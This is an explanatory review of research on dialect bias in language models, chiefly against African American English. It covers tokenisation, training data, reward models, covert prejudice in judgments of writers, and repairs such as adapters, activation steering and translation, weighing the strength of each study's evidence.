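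Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are strings of characters from a fixed list. Common words are usually single tokens. "Building" might be one token, while "buildin'" becomes three: "build", "in" and the apostrophe. Yang ran seven tokenisers, from GPT-2's to GPT-5's, on pairs of tweets and found that AAE took about 0.07 more tokens per word. That would add about 70 tokens to a 1,000-word message, a small extra cost for anyone who pays by the token.

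More tokens do not necessarily mean worse answers. Yang also counted tokens in rule-generated versions of five dialects, and the Indian and Singaporean English versions had fewer tokens than the mainstream text. Yang notes that the ranking loosely follows the incomes of the groups who speak each dialect, but six varieties of English are far too few to conclude much from that.

To test whether tokenization causes the accuracy gap, Yang had nine smaller models process ReDial one character at a time. If tokenization were the cause, the gap should have closed. It widened in five models and narrowed in four, about what chance would produce. The models' predictions as they processed the question were still more uncertain for AAE in 93% of the pairs, the same share as with ordinary tokens.

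This is good evidence that splitting "buildin'" into pieces when the model is used is not the main problem. It doesn't rule out tokenisers as a cause, because all nine models had learned from ordinary tokens during training, and any effects of that remained. A full test would compare a model trained on characters from the start with an otherwise identical model trained on tokens.

### Unfamiliar wording

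AAE is harder for models to predict, as "he a pastor" was for GPT-2. Lin and colleagues measured Llama-3.1-70B's perplexity at 17.5 on ReDial's AAE problems and 9.4 on the mainstream ones. They then added typing errors to the mainstream problems until they were as hard to predict as the AAE ones. The two larger models in this experiment still did worse on the AAE problems than on these.

Yang got a similar result with other kinds of damage. Deleting 15% of the characters from the mainstream problems roughly doubled their perplexity, while putting them in AAE multiplied it by about 1.65. Yet AAE lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average, and none of the damaged or translated versions lowered it by more than 1.2 points, so higher perplexity alone can't account for the gap.

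Lin and colleagues suspect that phrases and conversational habits not covered by lists of grammar rules contribute to the gap. They looked for the tokens that best separated the two versions of ReDial and found "gon" and "gotta", but also "up", which appears in phrases such as "wrap it up" where the mainstream prompt has "encode the answer". The more often such tokens appeared in a problem, the more GPT-4o's performance tended to drop (a correlation of −0.32). Features from a standard list of AAE grammar and vocabulary had a slightly weaker correlation with the drop (−0.26).

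That finding also points to a weakness in the benchmark. The AAE prompts are more conversational than the originals, with openings like "Aight, check this", because the instructions allowed the writers to add fillers. Part of the gap may come from informal language, which mainstream speakers also use, rather than from dialect. A third version of each problem, in casual mainstream English, would separate the two effects. Testing AAE speakers on the original and AAE versions would also help show whether some rewrites are simply less clear.

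### AAE in the training text

If models handle AAE badly, the obvious possible cause is the text they were trained on. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 public collections of training text with a program that estimates how closely a document resembles AAE.

| Collection | Documents classed as AAE | Share of the collection |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (lightly filtered) | 684,099 in a sample | 0.18% |
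| Dolma | 3,119,429 | 0.12% |
| C4 without its list of banned words | 447,032 | 0.11% |
| C4 | 280,604 | 0.07% |
| RedPajama | 63,189 | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu (educational text only) | 15,907 | 0.0009% |

These shares are tiny, and the true shares may be even smaller. Three AAE-speaking annotators with training in linguistics checked a sample from C4. They found AAE features in 45% of the documents that the program had rated 50% to 60% likely to be AAE, but in only 23% of those it had rated above 90%. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or names of artists such as Lil Wayne. But a search for whole documents will also miss an AAE quotation in a mainstream article.

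Deas and colleagues compare the shares with US demographics and call AAE underrepresented. That comparison is somewhat unfair because many people who speak AAE write in mainstream English, so even a perfect sample of the web would contain less AAE than conversation does. The shares still matter because a model can learn only from the text in its training data.

Much of the AAE in C4 isn't ordinary AAE. About 12% of the AAE documents overlapped substantially with hip-hop lyrics. Of the C4 texts that contained AAE features, the annotators thought 51% were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those didn't look as if a human had written them. Others were marketing, such as a company's invitation to "Ball out by clicking the link below". The annotators also judged 24.5% of the AAE texts in C4 to reinforce stereotypes, but that figure is unreliable because they agreed with one another no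 more than chance would predict.

Filters remove some of the AAE in a collection. C4's makers dropped every page containing a word from a block list of mostly obscene words. Based on the counts in the table, this removed 37% of the AAE documents but only about 8% of all documents. It also changed the mix of AAE grammar in the collection. Sentences that omit "is" or "are" were the most common AAE feature before filtering and much rarer afterwards.

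Many developers now use trained classifiers to pick out good text. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters on web pages and found that 13 were more likely to discard AAE than mainstream English. The pages were not translations of one another, so the filters may have reacted partly to subject matter or length. Most of the filters rated transcripts of natural AAE conversation above tweets and lyrics, but such transcripts are rare online. Deas and colleagues therefore think the choice of sources may matter more than the filters.

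A shortage of natural AAE is therefore a plausible cause of the quality gap, but this is unproven, because the study involved no model training and the training text for GPT-4o and Llama 3 is not public. The direct test would be to train two models that differ only in the amount of natural AAE in their training text, and run both on ReDial.

### What a model would learn from each version

Yang looked at pre-training in another way. After each prediction in training, a program slightly adjusts every number inside the model in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The full list of adjustments is called the gradient. Two texts that change the model in similar ways have similar gradients. One might expect a maths problem in AAE to have a similar gradient to the same problem in mainstream English.

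The comparison takes three steps. The first is to calculate the model's loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on a text x.

The gradient g(x) is the list of slopes that show how this loss would change if each number in the model changed slightly. The second step compares the gradients of two texts, a and b:

similarity(a, b) = g(a) · g(b) / (|g(a)| × |g(b)|)

This equals 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. (Real gradients have billions of entries, so Yang compressed each to 8,192 numbers.) The last step compares matched pairs with unrelated mainstream texts:

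z = (μ_pairs − μ_unrelated) / σ_unrelated

Here μ is an average similarity and σ is the spread among the unrelated texts. A positive z would mean that the model learns more similar things from two versions of one problem than from two different problems.

Yang found the opposite. Across nine models, the average similarity was 0.35 between the AAE and mainstream versions of a problem and 0.57 between unrelated mainstream problems. The average z was −2.64. Yang concludes that AAE content is harder for models to learn from than unrelated mainstream text.

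The measurement does not support such a strong claim. The loss includes every token, so the gradient mostly reflects a text's wording, and a model has to learn different things to predict "gotta" than to predict "must". The unrelated problems also come from one benchmark and probably share much of their stock phrasing, which would make their gradients similar regardless of topic.

Yang's controls suggest that gradient similarity has little to do with performance. Writing the mainstream problems in alternating capitals changed the gradient more than AAE did (a similarity of 0.29) but reduced accuracy far less. A pair's similarity also didn't predict whether models solved the problem. The gradients confirm that AAE is unusual input for these models, but they can't show when in training that became a disadvantage. Yang acknowledges that finding out would require training models under controlled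 conditions.

### Reward models

A reward model that judges AAE text poorly could pass that flaw on to any assistant that developers train with it. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 17 reward models gave the better of two answers the higher score on each of 1,843 prompts. It then repeated the test after converting the prompts and answers into AAE with a set of rules.

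Accuracy fell for all 17 reward models, by 4 points on average and by 7 at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one case, a reward model scored a refusal and an answer that disclosed a partner's iPhone PIN. It scored the refusal higher when the question was in mainstream English ("What is my partner's iPhone PIN?"), but scored the disclosure higher when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

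The reward models also gave lower scores to AAE answers in general. Mire and colleagues report the gap as Cohen's d, the average difference between paired scores divided by the spread of those differences. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The preference for mainstream answers ranged from 0.44 to 1.03.

When the prompt was in AAE, all 17 reward models still scored a mainstream answer higher than an AAE one, with effects between 0.34 and 0.85. Training against such scores would teach an assistant to reply in mainstream English whatever the user writes, and could encourage it to correct AAE silently when it edits. Replies in mainstream English may suit many people. Mire and colleagues cite research by Finch and colleagues (2025) in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy than one that used mainstream English.

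Yang tested ten reward models on ReDial, pairing each version of a problem with the same correct answer. Of the eight that scored the two versions differently, five favoured mainstream English and three favoured AAE. As a group, the reward models slightly favoured mainstream English in coding and slightly favoured AAE in logic and planning.

These inconsistent results may not matter much, because post-training mainly uses a reward model to compare answers to the same prompt. A slightly lower score for every answer to an AAE prompt should have little effect on what the assistant learns. Mire and colleagues' accuracy test is more informative because it measures whether the reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score.

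Yang also had the reward models score single words as replies to a question about the greatest thing ever. Words found only in the AAE texts, such as "lil" and "wanna", scored higher on average than words found only in the mainstream texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". So the reward models evidently don't always penalise AAE vocabulary. We can learn little else about dialect from this result, because "Calculate" would be a strange answer to that question in any dialect.

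### Rule-made and human-written AAE

Mire and colleagues' main results depend on AAE text produced by software. The software applies ten grammar rules, such as leaving out "is", and ten pronunciation rules, such as spelling "-ing" as "-in". When AAE speakers reviewed the grammar rules, they judged each one correct at least 91% of the time. In a separate review, AAE-speaking linguistics students rated texts altered by the pronunciation rules 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural. Speakers use these features some of the time and in some settings, while a program may apply them wherever they fit. If a reward model gives such text a lower score, the cause could be that the text sounds unnatural rather than that it is AAE.

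Mire and colleagues partly checked this with 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, and the clear preference for mainstream English disappeared. Six reward models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured AAE and two showed no significant difference. The effects ranged from 0.34 in favour of mainstream English to 0.65 in favour of AAE. This check is limited because most of the texts were tweets without a prompt, and reward models normally score answers to prompts. Still, the claim that reward models generally score AAE lower rests on the rule-made text, and the 4-point loss of accuracy has not been checked on human-written text.

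Lin and colleagues used rules to add AAE features to ReDial's mainstream English reasoning problems and tested five models at increasing feature densities. Accuracy generally fell as density rose, but even at the highest density, every model except Phi-3-Mini, the smallest, lost less accuracy than it did on the human-written AAE version. Rule-made AAE seems to understate the quality gap because the rules change the grammar but not the phrasing.

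The objection about synthetic dialect is right. It weakens the evidence on reward models, but it also strengthens the case that existing rule-based tests miss part of the problem.

Text written by people can also be unnatural. ReDial's writers translated exam questions into AAE on request, which people don't do in everyday life. One wrote "How much money John be missin'", using the habitual "be" although John is short of money only once. The tweets were written in AAE and then translated into mainstream English. A translation may be slightly awkward in any dialect, which would count against AAE in ReDial and against mainstream English in the tweets. That could explain some of the disagreement between the reasoning tests and the reward-model tests. Researchers could measure how much by testing models on problems written in AAE by its speakers and then translated into mainstream English.

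### Covert prejudice

Gaps in how models judge people need separate tests. Models that score voices can rate people lower because of their accents, and text-only models can do the same because of dialect.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted a method from linguistics called the matched guise, in which listeners rate the same message in two accents or dialects. They gave language models a text such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", or its mainstream equivalent, and had them predict what the writer was like. For each adjective, the method compares two probabilities:

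association = average of log [ P(adjective | AAE text) / P(adjective | mainstream text) ]

The prompts never mention race. If a model gave "lazy" a probability of 0.2% after the AAE texts and 0.1% after the mainstream ones (invented figures), the association would be log 2, or about 0.7. An association of zero would mean that dialect made no difference.

The five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked most strongly to AAE included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". Surveys from 1933 and 1951 had recorded the same three words among white Americans' most common stereotypes of African Americans. Overall, the 12 models' associations with AAE were more negative than any that researchers had recorded from people.

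When Hofmann and colleagues asked the models about African Americans by name, the answers were far more favourable than those about AAE speakers. The contrast was sharpest in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. Their strongest stereotypes about African Americans were all positive, while their strongest associations with AAE were all negative. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human-feedback training hid the prejudice without removing it. One plausible reason is that raters usually see answers to a single prompt. They can object to an insult about Black people, but they can't tell that a model would have described the writer more favourably if the prompt had been in another dialect.

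The prejudice also affected the models' decisions. They were less likely to match AAE speakers with any job, and the jobs they did suggest, such as cook or guard, needed less education than those they suggested for mainstream speakers, such as professor or economist. In hypothetical murder trials, they chose the death penalty more often when the defendant's statement was in AAE. These set-ups were artificial, and no court or employer had used the models this way. The AAE texts were not generated by rules, however, and texts in Appalachian English or with random errors did not produce the same pattern, so a general bias against non-standard writing can't explain it.

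### Ratings side by side

The newest model in that study was GPT-4. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.1-8B on 2,019 AAE tweets and human-written mainstream versions of them. The models rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, politeness and laziness. They rated each version alone in one condition and both versions together in the other.

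When the models rated each tweet alone, they scored the mainstream tweets better on nearly every trait, mostly by small or moderate amounts. The gap was among the widest for how articulate the writer seemed, with effects of about 0.6 to 0.7, and was close to zero for determination. Most of the gaps grew when the models rated the tweets side by side. DeepSeek-V3's effects rose by 52% on average and became large for every trait except determination.

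This matters because an employer who uses a model to draw up a shortlist is asking it to compare applicants. But real applicants don't send in two versions of the same message. The tweets differed only in dialect, so a model that had to rate both may have exaggerated that difference. The effect could be smaller when a model ranks people who said different things. The result also did not hold for every model. Other versions of Llama showed no consistent increase unless the prompt named the dialects.

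Some of the traits are hard to interpret because the mainstream versions may well be more formal than the tweets, and a rater could reasonably call formal writing more sophisticated. But a difference in formality is a much weaker reason to rate a writer as less intelligent.

Naming the dialects widened the side-by-side gaps for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini. Kondapally and colleagues say this contradicts the earlier finding that models respond more favourably when race is explicit. But Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans as a group, while this study labelled a piece of writing as AAE and asked for a score. A model could have learned to describe a group favourably and still give a text a lower score because it is labelled with that group's dialect.

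None of these comparisons shows whether models react to race or to the low prestige of AAE, since the dialect signals both. Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University designed an experiment to separate the two, which Dalhousie News described in *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026). They wrote 260 sets of sentences, each expressing the same meaning in mainstream US English, AAE, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Ten open-weight models then gave the writers more than half a million scores as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates.

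The models associated the dialects with different stereotypes. The two Nigerian varieties help separate the effects of race and prestige, because both suggest a Black speaker but only one is a standard language. If models rate Nigerian Pidgin and African American English lower but not Nigerian Standard English, low prestige is the better explanation. If they rate all three lower, race or foreignness probably plays a part.

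## Repairs tried on language models

Researchers have tried to narrow dialect gaps by retraining models, attaching small modules to them, changing their internal activations as they run, and changing the prompt. Outsiders can use only the last method on closed models such as GPT-5.5, because they can't access the weights.

### Retraining on more varieties of English

Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026), in *DiaLLM*, put three small open models through a full training pipeline for Australian, Indian and Northern British English. AAE was not a target. The pipeline had three stages:

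1. **Continued pre-training.** The models learned to predict about 20 million tokens of speech and writing from 18 national and regional varieties of English.
2. **Fine-tuning.** One set of models trained on ordinary answers in mainstream English. Another trained on answers that software had converted by rule into one of the three dialects.
3. **Alignment.** Painter and colleagues compared three methods. DPO learns from pairs of answers, here with the dialect version as the better one. GRPO and GSPO have the model write four answers, score them and push it towards the higher-scoring ones.

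Existing reward models often prefer mainstream answers, so Painter and colleagues built their own score for GRPO and GSPO:

reward = 0.8 × dialect + 0.1 × meaning₁ + 0.1 × meaning₂

The dialect term rises with the number of dialect features a classifier detects in the answer. The other two terms measure how close the answer is in meaning to a reference answer.

To test understanding, they used GLUE, a set of short language tasks, and a version of it that software had converted into AAE. These are the scores for the models fine-tuned on ordinary answers:

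| Model | Version of the test | Original model | After continued pre-training | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Mainstream | 68.4 | 59.1 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | AAE | 56.1 | 50.3 | 65.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mainstream | 52.9 | 46.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AAE | 43.2 | 38.8 | 43.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Mainstream | 62.8 | 50.6 | 50.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | AAE | 52.8 | 42.3 | 43.7 |

Continued pre-training lowered every score in the table. Fine-tuning on answers that contained no dialect then raised Qwen's AAE score well above where it started. The gap shrank for Llama and Gemma mainly because their mainstream scores fell. Qwen ended up scoring higher on the AAE version than on the original, an odd result that suggests the two averages may not cover quite the same tasks.

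Painter and colleagues attribute the level of understanding to the first two stages, because alignment then changed the AAE scores by less than two points. But they report no model that skipped continued pre-training, so the dialect text may have contributed nothing to Qwen's rise. Better evidence that the text helped comes from a sentiment test covering British, Indian and Australian English, where Qwen's score rose from 86.1 to 89.9 straight after continued pre-training. Llama's score on that test barely changed, and Gemma's fell.

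Writing in dialect improved at a different point in training. Two people per variety compared answers from versions of Llama to 25 casual questions. Excluding ties, they judged the version fine-tuned on dialect answers more dialectal than the ordinary assistant 84% of the time for Indian English and 87% for Northern British English, but only 48% for Australian English. For Indian and Northern British English, they also preferred the version aligned to one variety over the version aligned to all three.

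Results for understanding and writing differed partly because the tests of understanding only check whether a model picks the right label, not how it writes. The dialect score was also a poor measure of writing. GRPO raised it more than the other methods did, yet a language-model judge ranked GRPO's answers the least dialectal for all three varieties. In a separate count, Qwen's answers contained 0.87 dialect markers per 1,000 tokens after GRPO, compared with 2.34 after fine-tuning alone.

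The classifier that produced the score was trained on text converted by rules, so a model can score well without sounding like a real speaker. After GRPO, one answer meant to be in Northern British English described decisions that "align with me core values". Northern speakers do use "me" for "my", but it fits badly in a sentence otherwise written in corporate language.

The human evidence is thin, and some of it is inconsistent. The 84% for Indian English means that 36 of 50 votes went the same way, so the two judges must have agreed on at least 11 of the 25 pairs, or 44%, but the paper reports 28% agreement.

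Results in other languages are more encouraging. In *Low-Resource Dialect Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2026), Painter and colleagues continued the pre-training of three models on Québec French with little data and computing power. They report that this narrowed the dialect gap with limited damage to other abilities. In *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models* (2026), Mizumoto, Fujita and colleagues found that training on dialect data made speech-based models more robust to Japanese dialects. They define robustness as the score on dialect divided by the score on standard Japanese, so it can also rise when the standard score falls.

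### Dialect adapters

Retraining a model for each variety is expensive. An adapter is a cheaper alternative, a small network inserted between the layers of a finished model whose own weights stay fixed. Held, Ziems and Yang (2023), in *TADA*, trained one on 1,000 mainstream sentences paired with rule-made dialect versions. For each pair, training reduced

distance = | r(mainstream) − r(dialect) |

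where r is the list of numbers with which the model represents the whole sentence. A rival network also tried to tell the two dialects apart, and the adapter trained to fool it. Once the two versions look alike to the later layers, skills learned from mainstream text should carry over to the dialect. Training took about half an hour on one graphics card.

The adapter raised the average AAE score of RoBERTa, a small model that classifies text, from 74.7 to 77.5 on GLUE. The mainstream score was 83.5, so the adapter closed about a third of the gap. But roughly three-quarters of the gain came from one of the seven tasks, judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The labels for that task reflect mainstream grammar, so they make little sense after software has turned the sentence into AAE. On the other six tasks, the average gain was 0.8 points. Adapters for Indian and Nigerian English raised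 the average score by less than half a point, while the one for Singaporean English raised it by 3.9.

Later researchers tried to make adapters more flexible. *DADA* (2023) found that using a single AAE adapter for many tasks lowered a model's average score. Training a separate adapter for each grammatical feature and combining them as needed worked better. *Task-Agnostic Low-Rank Adapters for Unseen English Dialects* (Xiao, Held and colleagues, 2023) used linguists' knowledge of dialects to generate adapters for varieties that had no training data.

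None of that work covered the kind of model behind today's chatbots. *Predicting the Target Word of Game-playing Conversations using a Low-Rank Dialect Adapter* (Srirag, Joshi and Eisenstein, 2024) extended adapters to such models and tested them on transcripts of real conversations between Indian English speakers playing a word-guessing game. The adapter closed a quarter of the accuracy gap with American English, though guessing a word in a game is a narrow task. *Improving Dialect Robustness in Large Language Models via LoRA and Mixture-of-Experts* (Maheshwari, Rajpoot and colleagues, 2026) reports that its adapters beat ordinary fine-tuning on five open models, but only at detecting sentiment and sarcasm.

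### An audit of silent correction

Yang trained a simple classifier on the activations inside nine models as they answered ReDial questions. The classifier correctly identified whether a question was in AAE or mainstream English at least 99% of the time. A developer might therefore be able to change how a model responds to dialect by editing its activations directly.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tried this after auditing six open models. The researchers took 17,479 tweets that an earlier project had attributed to AAE speakers and had Gemini translate them into mainstream English and then back into AAE. Each model labelled all three versions as positive, negative or neutral.

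A label could change because the translation altered the meaning. To limit this, the audit kept only posts that got the same label in both AAE versions and had a back-translation that AAE speakers judged natural. The label still changed with the dialect for 13% to 48% of these posts, depending on the model.

The upper end of that range is misleading. The study's other figures make it possible to work out how often each model changed its label between the two AAE versions, where the dialect stayed the same:

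| Model | Label differs between two AAE versions | Label differs between AAE and mainstream | Same, stable posts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 5% | 15% | 13% |
| Phi-4 | 6% | 19% | 17% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 9% | 21% | 19% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 3% | 22% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 54% | 51% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 50% | 53% | 48% |

For the first four models, changing the dialect flipped the label at least twice as often as rewording the post within AAE, which is good evidence of a dialect effect. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama changed their labels about as often when the dialect stayed the same, so most of their inconsistency has little to do with AAE. Keeping only stable posts doesn't solve this, because a model that labels erratically will sometimes give the same label twice by chance. A range of 13% to 21% is a fairer summary.

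The audit also tested which dialect the models would continue in. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six models chose "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". Over the whole test, Phi-4 chose the mainstream continuation after AAE text 60% of the time, but Gemma chose the AAE one 63% of the time. When the researchers instead split the sentences at the midpoint, Phi-4 chose the AAE continuation 60% of the time, which they attribute to mismatched joins in the mainstream option.

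The preference for mainstream English was strongest with multiple negation, as in "ain't nobody". The study did not have the models edit anyone's writing, so "silently correct" is an inference from these preferences. Some of the preference may also be for tidy spelling. One of the AAE continuations reads "when Im On Hold For less Then 1 Minute it Would Hang Upp", which shows careless typing more than AAE grammar.

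### Activation steering

The repair adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal state while it runs, without retraining anything. It works as follows:

1. Run 7,000 pairs of AAE and mainstream texts through the model. At each layer, subtract the internal numbers for the mainstream text from those for the AAE text. The average difference, scaled to length 1, is that layer's "dialect direction", v.
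2. Find the layers that matter. Scramble the model's input for the AAE words in a sentence, then restore the original numbers at one layer at a time. Keep the four layers where restoring them does most to make the model favour an AAE continuation.
3. When the model is in use, change the internal numbers h at those four layers for every token:

h′ = h + β × w × v

Here w is larger for layers that mattered more in step 2, and β sets the overall strength. The researchers chose β for each model on 1,000 pairs and reported results on another 2,000.

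Steering raised how often models chose an AAE continuation for AAE text by 18 to 24 percentage points, compared with 6 to 12 for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. With steering, Phi-4's rate rose from 39% to 58%, and its sentiment labels for the two dialects agreed in 86% of cases, up from 74%. Three AAE speakers from the research team also compared steered and unsteered continuations of 200 posts without knowing which was which. They judged the steered one a better match for the writer's dialect in 73% of cases and the unsteered one in 10%.

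The side effects were mostly small. Mainstream text became less than 5% harder to predict for five models and 19% harder for Phi-3. Scores on general knowledge and maths tests changed by no more than 2.5 points. But too much steering does damage. At the highest strength, Phi-4's share of mainstream continuations after mainstream text fell from 89% to 68%.

The size of the benefit is somewhat uncertain because the unsteered model's results varied between tests. Unsteered Gemma chose AAE after AAE text 63% of the time in the audit but only 43% in the steering test, where steering raised the rate to 61%. The study attributes such differences to its use of separate sets of tweets, but a 20-point gap is large for samples from one collection. The gains over the unsteered model are still informative because both versions were tested on the same items.

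The steering directions and the test items also came from the same collection of tweets. In speech recognition, Whisper's gain from fine-tuning on CORAAL did not carry over to a film from one of the same towns, so testing steering on emails or essays would be more useful than further tests on tweets. Nobody has shown that steering helps a model solve problems written in AAE.

### Telling the model about dialect

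A prompt is much easier to change than a model's internal state. In the same study, instructing the models to treat AAE and mainstream English as equivalent and to judge only by meaning raised the share of AAE continuations after AAE text by 2 to 6 points. Four worked examples raised it by 5 to 10 points.

The instruction was a weak test of prompting because the two continuations were meant to have the same meaning, so a model that followed it would have no reason to prefer one over the other. But asking for the "most stylistically consistent" continuation didn't reliably help. It raised the share of AAE by about 6 points for Mistral and lowered it by about 6 points for Gemma.

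### Translating the question first

Another option is to turn the user's AAE into mainstream English before answering. When Lin and colleagues told models to rephrase ReDial problems in Standard English and then solve them, accuracy generally rose for both dialects. But AAE with rephrasing still scored below mainstream English without it. The responses were also longer, so an AAE speaker paying by the token would pay more.

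Klisura, Bernaga Torres and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Agent Framework for Mitigating Dialect Biases in Privacy Policy Question-Answering Systems*, added a check. One prompt describes the user's dialect and has the model translate the question. A second has it answer from the privacy policy. The model then compares the answer with the original question and can send it back for revision up to twice. These are GPT-4o mini's scores out of 100 on one of two sets of questions:

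| Method | Mainstream | Rural AAE | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 39.4 | 34.4 | 5.0 points |
| Plain prompt with examples | 60.5 | 57.3 | 3.2 points |
| Translate, answer and check | 60.1 | 58.8 | 1.3 points |
| Translate, answer and check, with examples | 61.1 | 59.5 | 1.6 points |

The mainstream score also rose by 21 points, so most of the improvement was not specific to dialect. The rest usefully narrowed the gap. On the other set of questions, however, the gap between mainstream English and rural AAE grew from 0.9 to 2.0 points without examples, although both scores rose.

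Without examples, the check raised the average score across dialects from 53 after a single translation to 59. The model changed 23% of its first answers; 63% of those changes helped and 24% did harm.

Translation is practical because it needs no training data and no access to the model's weights, so anyone building on a closed model could add it now. It may also work without identifying the user's dialect. When Klisura and colleagues removed the dialect description, the score after checking fell by only 0.7 points. Not having to identify the dialect would help because *DialectLLM* (2026) found that models tend to mistake Indian and Irish English for British English.

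The first objection to translating AAE into mainstream English is that it can lose meaning. A model that doesn't recognise habitual "be" could translate "I be in my office by 7:30" as a plan for one day rather than a routine. The same model would then check the translation, so it could miss the error. The published test probably understates this risk because software generated its AAE questions by applying rules to mainstream English ones, so the translator mostly had to reverse those rules.

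Translation also treats AAE as something to remove. That may not bother a user who only wants to know whether an app sells their data, but it would be a problem for someone who wants help writing a story or a message to a friend in AAE. Klisura and colleagues warn that translation may reinforce dominant norms at the expense of the dialect. Users should at least be able to turn translation off.

### What the tests covered

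| Repair | AAE written by people? | More than one non-mainstream dialect? | Access to the model's weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining (Painter and colleagues) | No, rule-made | Yes | Needed |
| Adapter (Held and colleagues) | No, rule-made | Yes | Needed |
| Adapter for chatbot-style models (Srirag and colleagues) | No AAE, but real Indian English | No | Needed |
| Activation steering | Yes, tweets | No | Needed |
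| Instructions and examples in the prompt | Yes, tweets | No | Not needed |
| Rephrasing first (Lin and colleagues) | Yes, rewritten exam problems | No | Not needed |
| Translating and checking (Klisura and colleagues) | No, rule-made | Yes | Not needed |

No repair in the table has been tested on both human-written AAE and other dialects. Those tested on several dialects used rule-generated AAE or no AAE. None of the studies reports that a company has used the repair it tested in a deployed model. The studies also barely address the judgement gap, since none measured whether a repaired model would still rate an AAE speaker as less intelligent or suggest a worse job.

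## Where the comparison between speech recognition and language models holds and fails

Repairs matter less if each new generation of models narrows the dialect gaps by itself. Many people expect this, because errors fall for everyone as models improve, and a model that solves 99% of problems written in African American English can be at most one point better in mainstream English. Others expect the gaps to last until developers measure them and work on them, because a developer who tests only mainstream English can't notice how well the model works for other speakers.

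### Evidence that general progress narrows gaps

The best evidence in speech recognition comes from comparing model sizes. On the Speech Accent Archive, the gap between native and non-native speakers was 8.3 points for Whisper's smallest model and 3.3 for its largest, though nobody had designed the larger model for accents. In *OWLS*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained recognisers with 0.25 to 18 billion parameters on up to 360,000 hours of speech in 150 languages. They report that the larger ones did better on languages and dialects with little training data.

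For language models, *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) took the questions that each of three models had answered correctly in mainstream English and counted how many it then got wrong in other varieties:

| Variety and type of question | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern US English, yes-or-no | 8.8% | 6.1% | 4.6% |
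| Singaporean English, yes-or-no | 16.6% | 11.8% | 7.6% |
| Southern US English, exam | 16.2% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| Singaporean English, exam | 21.5% | 10.0% | 11.2% |

The weakest model lost the most in every row. Some of that loss probably came from lucky guesses that changed. Weak models guess more, and a model that guesses the answer to a yes-or-no question will often change its guess when the wording changes, whatever the dialect. On the exam questions, GPT-4o mini was no steadier than Mistral.

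GPT-4o's results on ReDial are more persuasive. Telling it to reason step by step cut the gap between its scores in mainstream English and AAE from 11.6 points to 4.3, although the instruction had nothing to do with dialect. Newer models often reason like this without being told.

### Evidence that gaps last

Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, tested the idea that scale evens things out. They trained 255 small language models on three collections of text, with computing budgets that differed by a factor of 100. Error usually falls with computing power F along a curve of the form

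error = α × F^(−β)

where α sets the starting level and β how fast the error falls. Dividing one group's curve by another's gives the ratio gap at any scale:

ratio = γ × F^(Δβ)

Here γ is the initial ratio and Δβ is the comparison group's β minus the other group's. If Δβ is positive, the group that started behind also improves more slowly, and the ratio grows as scale increases.

The models predicted written English from different countries. For each tenfold increase in computing power, the gap with US English narrowed by 0.3% to 0.5% for Canada and hardly changed for Singapore. It widened by 0.3% to 0.8% for Nigeria and by 0.5% to 0.9% for Sri Lanka. With one of the three text collections, Nigerian and Singaporean English started within a percentage point of each other, but at the largest scale Nigerian English was about 5% behind US English and Singaporean English about 2%.

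With that collection, the same models did close most of the gap between school subjects. They started 29% behind on humanities questions compared with science and maths, and ended within 5%. So scale does even out some differences, but it is unclear whether it does the same for dialects. These changes for dialects are small, and the models were tiny compared with commercial ones. Prediction error is also a poor guide to accuracy. Deleting 15% of the characters in ReDial problems made them harder to predict than putting them in AAE did, but reduced accuracy less.

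None of the varieties was AAE. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the report on DeepMind's Gopher models, provides older evidence on AAE. It compared how well the models predicted tweets that resembled African American and white users' language. Larger models predicted both kinds better, but at about the same rate, so the gap did not close. On ReDial, Lin and colleagues found no dependable benefit from model size. In a related case, *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) found no reliable evidence that larger open-weight models had a smaller gap between English and other languages.

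Some of the disagreement comes from how the gap is measured. If GPT-5.5's successor halves the error rates on ReDial in both dialects, the gap falls from 3.1 points to about 1.5, but the ratio of the error rates stays at 1.35. A shrinking absolute gap is therefore consistent with both expectations. If general progress favours the speakers who are behind, the ratio should fall towards 1.0 without any work on dialect. If it doesn't, the ratio should stay the same or rise, and some releases should be worse for AAE than the ones they replace.

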